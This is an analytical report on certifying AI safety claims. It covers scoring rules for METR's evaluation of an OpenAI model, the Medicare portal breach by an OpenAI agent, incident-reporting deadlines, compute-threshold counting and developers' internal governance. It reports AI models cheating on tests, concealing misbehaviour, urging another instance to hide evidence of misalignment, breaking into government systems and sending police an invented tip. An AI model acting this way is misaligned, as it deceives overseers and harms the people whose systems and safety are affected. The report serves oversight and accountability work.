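Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It completes four and fails two without cheating, and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 67% if they discard those attempts, and 80% if they count them as successes. If testers have already estimated b as 0.5 from shorter tasks, the time horizon is about 9, 80 or 320 hours, respectively. No task in the example takes a person longer than 20 hours, so the two larger figures are extrapolations.

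The last records are the drafts and the reviewers' comments on them. METR wrote that none of its figures was robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, whose model it was testing, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. The conclusion that matters most for safety therefore rests mainly on evidence other than METR's measurement.

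OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR understood informally that they were checking for confidential material, and says their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What an officer would miss

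Suppose the officer's briefing covers all this in one line: "METR time horizon: 11.3 hours." The figure is correct and follows METR's standard method. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. She would probably see nothing unusual and read on.

She wouldn't know that another scoring rule gives a time horizon of nearly seven working weeks, or that METR had detected cheating at a higher rate in the model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating is arguably a more important safety finding than the time horizon. METR also listed concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies.

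A single figure would have misled her less about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated its time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

Each way of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol is defensible. Counting cheats as failures is fair if the score is meant to show whether a customer could rely on the model to do the job as set. If it is meant to show what the model could do against its operator's wishes, it seems odd to give no credit for finding and exploiting a bug, since that is part of the worrying capability. Discarding the cheats avoids that argument, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. A developer that wants its model to look safe will prefer the lowest figure, while its sales staff may prefer the highest. An officer who sees all three figures can at least ask who chose between them and why.

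Fewer recorded incidents would not necessarily be reassuring. METR took some comfort in the model misbehaving fairly openly and OpenAI's monitoring catching it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry that it had learned to evade detection. An officer who reads that incidents have fallen by 80% since the last model should ask what changed in the monitoring.

### Facts and opinions in one certificate

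An officer can verify parts of a finding without understanding the science. She can have someone outside the test team compare the model version in the run log with the version the company released, and recompute the published score from the individual scores. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these checks would confirm the figure of 11.3 hours, but they would also confirm the other two figures.

Judging whether a test was adequate takes expertise, and experts may disagree. OpenAI uses evaluations with performance levels set in advance, but its decision on whether a model has reached a risk threshold also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and nobody can check that judgement against a log. It is also impossible to verify before release that a safeguard will hold. Testers can report that 20 people spent two weeks trying to break it and failed, but other people, or the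 same people with more time, might succeed.

A certificate should therefore treat these claims differently:

| Claim | Evidence | What the officer should certify |
|---|---|---|
| The test ran on the released model | Run log and version numbers | That it did |
| The score matches the log | Recount by someone outside the test team | That it does, and who recounted |
| The report discloses exclusions and scoring choices | List of discarded or rescored attempts | That she asked the testers for the list, and that the report includes every choice they said would materially change the result |
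| The test was adequate | Expert opinion | Which expert thinks so, on what grounds, and whether any tester disagreed |
| A safeguard will hold | Attempts to break it, which can't settle the matter | Who tried, for how long, and what happened |

For the last two claims, she should also state what would change the experts' minds. OpenAI says it already documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate this reasoning.

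One objection is that an officer could use experts' opinions to avoid responsibility, even though she chooses the experts and can release a model despite their doubts. The certificate should therefore state that she read the disagreement and approved the release anyway, so that she can't later claim she only passed on what the experts told her.

### The Medicare portal

Evaluation staff know they are running a test, but people who record incidents often start with a strange log entry and have to work out whether anything happened. OpenAI faced this problem in 2026, when one of its internal agents broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

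The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it turned to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The main dates below come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and from press reports of the announcement and the hearing.

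| Date in Australia | Event | Who knew, as far as the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | Nobody |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | The security team |
| September 10, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | OpenAI only, because the email goes unnoticed |
| September 11, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily sweep | Those staff |
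| September 14 and 15 | They alert technology executives and confirm the vulnerability | The agency's technical leadership |
| About September 19 | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | Senior government |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |
| October 6 | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises to a parliamentary committee | The public |

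The break-in happened between about 4am and 5am, when it was still June 18 in the United States. According to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learned of it only because its agents had also attacked the technology company Hugging Face and OpenAI was reviewing its earlier training for similar incidents. At least 29 days then passed before anyone emailed Australia.

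Kwon gave the committee two reasons for this delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. Both explanations are plausible and could be true without anyone having hidden anything, but they are the company's own account. OpenAI's written procedure has a similar order, describing how the company detects an incident, judges its severity and investigates it before describing how it decides whether to tell outsiders.

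OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public. It wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and that its review "found no evidence" that the model had accessed patient-level records. This careful wording describes the review's findings and doesn't guarantee what the model did. The government was not confident it knew what the model had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on September 22, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

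It is less clear who else at OpenAI knew in August. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The meeting doesn't show that Altman knew about the breach by then. Either he knew and could have told Marles in person, or his security team had held the information for about three weeks without it reaching him. Internal messages from between August 12 and September 10 would be more useful to an investigator than anything Kwon said in October.

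Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. He told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident. He said this had let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours.

### When a company knows

No reporting deadline applied because, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out, companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents. But the dates show how much a deadline could depend on whose knowledge counts.

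The European Union's code for AI developers gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach from when the provider "becomes aware" of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If a similar rule had applied to the Medicare breach and the security team's knowledge counted as the company's, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by August 17 at the latest.

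Under the ordinary law of agency in the United States and similar legal systems, a company usually can't gain time by telling its senior officers late. The law generally treats a company as knowing what an employee knows if the fact matters to that employee's job. The company would therefore be treated as knowing about a breach if a security analyst whose job is to find breaches knew about it, but probably not if only a recruiter did. The rule has an exception for employees who act against the company, such as one hiding his own theft from it. A reporting law can also set its own rule. The American rule on health data breaches, for example, treats a breach as discovered on the first day that any employee or agent, other than the culprit, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence.

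The analyst also has to know enough about an incident for the reporting deadline to start. OpenAI presumably had some record of the agent's activity from June 19, but nobody learns of an incident from an unread log. An analyst might notice odd traffic on a Monday, suspect a breach on Wednesday and confirm it two weeks later. Starting the deadline at confirmation would give companies a reason to investigate slowly, while starting it at the first suspicion would send regulators too many false alarms. Reasonable belief, the test in New York and Illinois, seems a fair compromise, as long as the company records when the analyst formed that belief.

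An automatic alarm makes it harder to establish what a company knew. If the alarm goes off on a Friday night and nobody looks until Monday, the company can argue that no human knew over the weekend. The ordinary rule attributes employees' knowledge to the company, but it may not cover what software detected. A test of what the company would have known with reasonable diligence handles this better, because a company that installs an alarm can be expected to respond to it.

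A company can keep a promise to report incidents within days of detecting them and still take months to detect one. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that Anthropic would notify the authorities "within a matter of days or sooner" of detecting a breach. Three days later, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

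Lawmakers could start the reporting deadline when a diligent company would have found the incident, but a company might then prefer not to search its old records, like Arlen and Kraakman's firm. In November, Australia's government accepted a review's proposals for mandatory reporting within a fixed time, and HeadTopics reports that companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. The review also proposed an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Together, these measures could work fairly well if the protection is large enough to give companies a reason to search their old records.

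Outsiders also need to know when the company learned of an incident and when it reported it. After OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from the company but would not say when the report arrived, according to Fortune (2026). The public couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met any deadline that applied.

### Records made by AI systems

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public. According to Information Age, OpenAI's AI models were helping to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. People could not have read all the data behind Kwon's statement, so an officer who certifies the result of such a review relies on staff who in turn rely on software.

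Anthropic said that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Bot Mutiny reports that Orr could not say whether customers had used Anthropic's models on those systems, and cited the company's policy of "zero data retention". The finding may be true of every transcript Anthropic has, but it can't cover records the company didn't keep. A certificate should state which records were searched, much as a compute total should state which clusters it includes.

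In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had made the ratings behind this figure, which is useful to know but doesn't test whether the ratings are right. Outsiders would need the underlying work, the instructions to the rating model and a set of ratings by people to confirm the figure.

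The human ratings matter because a rating model that is usually right can still greatly overstate the share of work led by AI. Suppose AI leads 10% of a company's work. The model correctly labels 90% of that work as led by AI, but it also gives that label to 15% of the rest. It would report 0.9 × 10% + 0.15 × 90% = 22.5%, more than twice the true share, even though it is right about 85% of the time. If people rechecked 200 randomly chosen items, on average they would find 45 with the label and disagree with 27 of those labels. The check might take a few days, and an officer could understand the result without knowing how the model works.

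If a company replaces its rating model between two measurements, part of any rise may come from the new model. An officer should ask for the same model to rate both periods, and for people to check a sample from each.

The rating model may also make the same mistakes as the models whose work it rates, particularly if the same company trained them in similar ways. Worse, it might not be neutral. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included a model trying to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developer did not intend. It would be unwise to let a model be the only reviewer of logs about its own behaviour. Staff should keep the original transcripts where the reviewing model can't alter them, and record that model's exact version and instructions, so that a person or a different model can repeat the review.

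## How training compute is counted and who can vouch for it

Engineers estimate a compute total, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, from other records. Two competent engineers can reach estimates on opposite sides of the 10²⁶ threshold, which makes the total harder to certify than a simple count would be.

Developers have two main methods for counting training compute, one based on the size of the model and the amount of data, and the other on the chips and how long they ran. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes both and lets developers use either. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the EU's AI Act on them.

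### Counting from the model and the data

The first method commonly uses this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model processes during training, and a token counts again each time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer had 61 billion tokens but trained on them 164 times, so the correct token count was about 10 trillion.

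The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training. When the model predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. An engineer who counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation will get half the usual total. The US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have told companies to count them as two.

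A model with 800 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

The formula suits a dense transformer, a common language model design that uses every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 800 billion parameters but uses only 100 billion per token, an engineer who puts 800 billion into the formula will overstate the training compute about eightfold.

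Long documents cause the opposite error, because the model also compares tokens with each other and the formula ignores those operations. The omission is small for short texts, but it comes to roughly two-thirds of the formula's answer for a model with layers 16,384 numbers wide trained on texts of 131,072 tokens. The Commission's guidelines treat the omission as negligible if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the text, which is true of practically every language model. The usual test compares a twelfth of the token count with the width of the layers, so the guidelines may contain an error.

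For this method, an engineer needs the training log, which shows the number of training steps and the number of tokens in each, and the file that defines the model's design. Research staff normally keep both.

### Counting from chips and time

The second method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip could do in a second, measured in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieved. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If the number of chips changes during training, the engineer calculates the compute for each period and adds up the results.

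Suppose a developer runs 28,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At full speed they would do 2.42 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation the total is about 9.7 × 10²⁵, just under the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws, and at 45% it is 1.09 × 10²⁶, just over it. The total reaches the threshold at about 41.3%, so one engineer's estimate of utilisation decides whether the company is a frontier developer. The Commission assumed 50% in its worked examples, and an engineer who used that figure would get 1.21 × 10²⁶.

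An engineer can misestimate utilisation in several ways. Monitoring software often reports utilisation as the share of time a chip was doing anything at all, but a chip can be busy 95% of the time while achieving 40% of its peak speed. A chip also has more than one peak speed, because manufacturers quote higher speeds for less precise numbers and still higher speeds for calculations that skip zeros. An engineer who measures utilisation against one peak and multiplies it by another can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

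Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the first method's answer by what the chips could have done at full speed. This is a sensible way to tune a cluster, but if they then use that utilisation figure in the second method, they will get the first method's answer back. An officer who hears that "both methods agree" will then have no further evidence that the answer is right.

For the second method, an engineer needs a list of the chips, the scheduler logs showing which jobs ran on them and for how long, the manufacturer's specifications, and a measurement of how fast the chips worked. Infrastructure staff keep most of these.

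### What belongs in the total

Suppose the engineer settles on 40%, and the 9.7 × 10²⁵ figure covers only the original training run. Other staff then use 5% more compute to fine-tune the model on narrower data and improve it by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good answers. The total is now about 1.02 × 10²⁶, so the model crosses the threshold anyway.

California's law counts this later work. Its definition, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has a nearly identical definition, with "substantial" in place of "material". A figure of 5% may also be too low now. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the original run made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers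 now rely heavily on other methods that can use a lot of compute.

The American definitions leave many other questions unanswered. The European Commission answers more of them, starting from a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets out the preferences of an industry group whose members include major AI developers.

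| Type of compute | EU guidelines | California and FRONTIER Act definitions | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | No specific rule |
| Generating training data that isn't public | Count, including discarded data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned runs and versions | Leave out if only people learned from them | Not mentioned | Leave out |
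| Merged models | Count the training of all the merged parts | Not mentioned | Count together if the developer trained the merged model further |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Not mentioned | Leave out |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | Leave out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | Leave out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Generated data can add more to the compute total than it appears to. A model uses about two operations per parameter to generate a token, because generation needs no backward pass. Suppose staff want a trillion tokens of practice problems, so they have an 800-billion-parameter model write ten trillion and keep the best tenth. Generating all ten trillion takes 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the EU guidelines, the developer adds the whole amount, which raises the total from 9.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.13 × 10²⁶. If it wrongly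 added only the compute for the data it kept, the total would be 9.8 × 10²⁵. The discarded data is also what a team is most likely to delete when it cleans up its files, so the researcher who generated it may have to record the amount at the time.

In California, a lawyer could argue that compute used to generate training data does not count, because the data existed before the "original training run" began. I doubt the Attorney General would welcome that argument, but nothing in the definition clearly rules it out. The case for counting is stronger for answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, since the law names reinforcement learning. An engineer who multiplies six by the parameter count and the number of tokens used to adjust the model may still miss the compute used to write those answers, because many of them may never lead to an adjustment.

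Whether a failed run counts depends on what staff do next. If they abandon it and start again from nothing, keeping only what they learned, the guidelines exclude its compute. If they start the new run from the old one's parameters, the old run counts. When a cluster crashes and staff restart from a copy saved a day earlier, the chips repeat that day's work. The second method counts the work twice and the first counts it once, so the two methods will give different totals for a long run with frequent crashes, even if nobody has made a mistake.

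Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again when needed. In the extreme case, this adds about a third to the work the chips do. Neither the Commission nor the Forum wants these repeated calculations included in the total, so an engineer who measures the chips' actual arithmetic must subtract them.

The weakest exclusion is probably the one for compute used to train a larger model that then teaches a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A developer could use 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model it never sells, use that model to teach a much smaller one, and report only the compute for the smaller model and the distillation itself. In the United States, the law would still cover the company, because training the larger model makes it a frontier developer, but the product that customers use could fall below the threshold.

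A company that modifies somebody else's model doesn't have the original records. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the EU guidelines suggest treating the modifier as a provider in its own right if the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. California avoids most of this problem by covering only companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

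### How close an estimate has to be

The EU guidelines require an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. The developer must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. For a reported figure of 9.7 × 10²⁵, the true total could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.26 × 10²⁶. This range matters little in Europe, where the threshold is 10²⁵ and the model is far above it, but it is too wide to determine whether the American laws apply.

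The American definitions set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, but they allow no margin of error and prescribe no method for counting. The Frontier Model Forum would let developers use shortcuts that together change the total by less than 5%, though 5% is enough to take the example over the threshold.

The choice of counting method doesn't matter legally for a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, because every reasonable method puts it on the same side of the threshold. A developer near the threshold should decide how to measure utilisation before training starts, because an engineer who chooses between 40% and 45% afterwards will know which figure the employer would prefer.

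The European Commission also wants developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, since they plan and reserve their chips in advance. If the total will pass 10²⁵, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how they got it. If it won't, they must keep monitoring through training and for as long as the model is in use. In California, too, a company that intends to pass the threshold can become a frontier developer when it starts training. An executive who approved the budget for a run therefore can't claim that only the engineers knew its size.

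### Wider counts and outside checks

Some proposals would count much more. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for limits on advanced AI, would have developers count every computation that could have changed the model's output, including data preparation and the training of any other model whose output fed into this one. The count would continue back through earlier models until it reached material that a person had changed significantly. This would close the distillation gap. But the web pages used to train a model may include text generated by hundreds of other companies' models, and no engineer could honestly vouch for the compute behind all those models.

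A narrower count is easier to certify but also easier to get around, and I can't see a rule that avoids this trade-off entirely. The Commission's compromise is reasonable for a report that somebody has to sign, because the developer can keep records of everything it must count. The Forum's version is narrower, and the Forum's members would benefit from lower totals, but it treats abandoned runs and repeated calculations the same way the Commission does.

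Regulators mostly have to take the developer's word for training compute totals, however they define them. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size*, a post about international agreements on AI, argues that rival countries could not rely on self-reports and would need a technical way to estimate the size of a training run. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, which covers the problem of verifying both the runs that developers declare and those they don't.

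### A reporting rule that Washington dropped

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and on any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines. The US government could then have compared the compute used in training with the capacity of the clusters. Companies would also have reported their plans for the next six months. The department thought at most 15 companies exceeded either threshold.

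The cluster threshold was a useful addition. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 29 days to do 10²⁶ operations, so an official who knew about the cluster could have asked why its owner had never reported a large run. The threshold would not have caught the developer in the example, though, because its 28,000 chips have a combined peak of 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the company would not have had to report either its cluster or its training run.

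The proposal was also less clear than the later laws about whether compute from separate stages should be added together. It defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but it applied the threshold to "any AI model training run", so a company might have argued that each stage was a separate run.

The proposed rule *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) seems never to have taken effect. Comments on it closed in October 2024, and a copy of its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed it as a proposal that November. It was based on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as repealed. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the rule would have let the government collect information from companies indefinitely,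 whereas earlier industry surveys each covered a single point in time.

### Testing one record against another

A company can check its own total without waiting for a regulator, because several departments keep records that ought to be consistent.

| Record | What it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Which jobs ran, on which chips, for how long | Clusters outside the scheduler, jobs with the wrong label, and how fast the chips worked |
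| Cloud bills | Whether the logs cover all the rented chip time | Chips the company owns, and the difference between training, serving customers and sitting idle |
| Chip inventory | The most the company's own chips could have done | Rented chips, and what any chip was doing |
| Electricity use | Whether about the right number of chips ran for about the right time | The purpose of the work, and small differences in speed |
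| Training log | How many tokens the model processed | Stages with separate logs, and data that staff generated elsewhere |

Cloud bills are probably the best way to check whether a compute count has left out a cluster, which is a realistic worry. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* names Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained across several clusters. In the compute case from the start of this report, the second cluster did 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That takes about 14 million chip-hours on chips like those in the example, at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, the company would have paid around $28 million, and somebody in finance will have approved the bill.

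A bill can also differ from the compute count when nothing is wrong, because companies reserve chips they don't use and serve customers from the same account. The finance team will usually need an engineer to explain the difference. That is fine as long as the engineer backs up the explanation with records, and someone other than the person who made the original count looks at them.

The chip inventory sets an upper limit on training compute. If the developer owns 28,000 of these chips and rents none, it can't have done more than 2.42 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, but the inventory can't show that the developer did fewer than 10²⁶.

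Electricity use is a helpful check on reported compute because the meter may belong to a utility with no stake in the result. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draws 1.4 kilowatts, 28,000 chips use about 94 gigawatt-hours in 100 days. A bill for 120 gigawatt-hours would suggest that other machines were running. But chips draw a good deal of power even when they are waiting, so an officer can't tell from a meter reading whether they achieved 40% or 45% of their peak speed.

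None of the first four records does much to test utilisation, the number that the example depends on. Bills, inventories and electricity use help show how many chips ran and for how long. If they all match the scheduler logs, the company has good evidence for two of the four numbers in the second method, but very little for utilisation.

The training log helps here, provided the engineers measured utilisation directly and didn't derive it from the first method. Suppose the log shows that the 800-billion-parameter model processed 24 trillion tokens. The first method then gives 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations. Dividing that by the most the 28,000 chips could have done in 100 days shows that they must have averaged about 48% of their peak. If the engineers never measured more than 42%, either some of the training happened on chips that aren't on the list or the parameter or token count is wrong, and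 the officer can ask which.

Someone who wants to deceive can still alter several records or run a job under another project's name. The cross-checks make this harder because that person needs help from more than one department. They are better at catching honest omissions, such as a training run that an engineer left out because he thought another team had counted it.

### Who can vouch for which part

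Infrastructure staff can vouch for which clusters the logs cover, how long each job ran, how they measured utilisation and what the chips' peak speed was. They often can't tell whether a job called "test-7" became part of the final model or was discarded.

Research staff can vouch for the number of parameters, the number of tokens in each training stage, the data they generated and discarded, and where the model's starting parameters came from. But a researcher who submits jobs through a shared interface may not know which building they ran in, so she can't reliably confirm that the list of clusters is complete.

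Finance staff can vouch that the listed clusters account for what the company paid for chips, cloud services and power, or state how much of that spending is unaccounted for. They can't vouch for how many operations training used, and a certificate shouldn't require them to.

Somebody also has to make a legal judgement about what the law includes, such as whether discarded data counts in California. If an engineer makes that judgement by leaving a row out of a spreadsheet without telling anyone, nobody with legal training will review it.

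The officer can fairly certify that she received these statements, that the total includes every stage the staff listed, that someone compared the two methods and explained the difference, and that the report states the assumptions correctly. She can't fairly certify a single exact number. If her engineers put utilisation between 38% and 42%, the original run in the example took between 9.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, and she should report that range.

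An executive shouldn't certify that a model is below the compute threshold when the estimated range extends above it, because she doesn't know that it is. It is safer for the company to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The company would then have to publish reports that the law may not require, which costs money and reveals information to competitors, but if itNeglected a required report it could be fined even for an honest mistake. A company that dislikes both options can pay for a better measurement. For example, engineers who didn't make the first estimate could time a random sample of training steps, which may narrow the range enough to show whether the model crossed the threshold.

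Whatever she signs should state the date and the model version it covers. Training has used 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations so far, so a little over 3% more would take the model past the threshold. A product team could do that in an ordinary update without anyone thinking to tell her.

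## How an AI developer can assign the duties

If a product team takes a model past the compute threshold in an ordinary update, it may never tell the officer, because nobody gave the team that job. Developers assign such jobs mostly through internal policies. The published parts of these policies are fairly clear about who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but they contain much less about who is accountable for the records used for that decision.

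### Who decides at the leading developers

Anthropic publishes the most detailed procedure. Its first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts assess the risks and write the draft, and other staff check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and this criticism, then decide whether to approve the draft.

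They then send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. The board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models. If the engineer in the compute case had entered "main cluster only" as criticism of a draft under this procedure, the note would have reached the chief executive.

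Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions, interprets the policy, oversees its resources and receives reports that the company has broken it, so the officer could judge a complaint about their own decision. To limit this, Anthropic lets staff complain instead to an executive outside the officer's reporting line, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one director. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

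At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A spokesperson said in 2025 that the group's leaders serve one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the determinations from these reviews "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so an outsider can't tell which ones the group saw.

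For legal compliance, OpenAI names companies instead of people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible under California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited under the EU's code. This makes it clear who would pay a fine, but not which person an engineer should contact with a doubt about a figure.

Assigning a duty to a team also carries a risk, because the company may dissolve the team. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI had a Preparedness team write regular reports for the advisory group. By August 2026 the company had dissolved the team and given its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Three months earlier, OpenAI had listed its head of preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its governance framework. A developer should name a successor for each reporting duty before a reorganisation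 takes effect.

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 were less specific about who was responsible. Under its framework, Google DeepMind would send plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, while Meta would leave the decision to senior leaders. xAI came closest to naming an accountable person, since it planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each main area of risk, but a risk owner doesn't necessarily control the records about that risk.

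### Three lines and four layers

Banks and many other large companies divide this work using the "three lines" model. Operating staff, the first line, run the business and manage its risks. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, set standards and challenge the operating staff. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the first two are doing their jobs and report directly to the board.

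Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues for applying the model to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*. Researchers and engineers would form the first line, and a risk team or ethics committee could belong to the second. He argues that this would expose risks nobody is covering, make risk management more effective and help directors oversee managers. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he adds that auditors could also receive whistleblowers' reports. But he warns that auditors create friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practice. This last limit matters greatly for safety tests, because few auditors can tell whether an AI model was tested rigorously enough.

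The model's record in banking is not very encouraging either. Many banks used some form of it before the 2008 financial crisis, and Wells Fargo's risk staff did not stop the misconduct in its Community Bank.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has a similar structure with four layers. Infosecurity Magazine describes them as follows:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
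- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems found;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the control teams and from both kinds of auditor.

The accord's second layer seems to combine the second and third lines, so one team could advise engineers on a control and later audit it. Under the three lines model, separate people would do these jobs, and the auditors would not answer to the managers they audit. The accord makes up for some of this with an outside auditor. But according to the National Law Review, the accord sets no standards for the auditor's independence or methods, doesn't require anyone to publish the results, and leaves open what the committee must do about a serious finding.

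All four layers also concern controls over models rather than reports, so an auditor could find that a developer's monitoring works well even while the developer publishes an incorrect statement about it. A company that adopts the accord should have the same internal team trace a sample of published claims back to the logs.

### Would a director pay for ignoring an auditor?

Scott Kupor, a venture capitalist who became director of the US Office of Personnel Management in 2025, has claimed that board members could be personally liable for ignoring the auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so any liability would have to come from existing law, most likely Delaware's duty of oversight.

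According to Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, directors breach that duty only if they act in bad faith, and a court will look for a sustained or systematic failure. Directors who breach it can be liable even if the company has shielded them from liability for carelessness.

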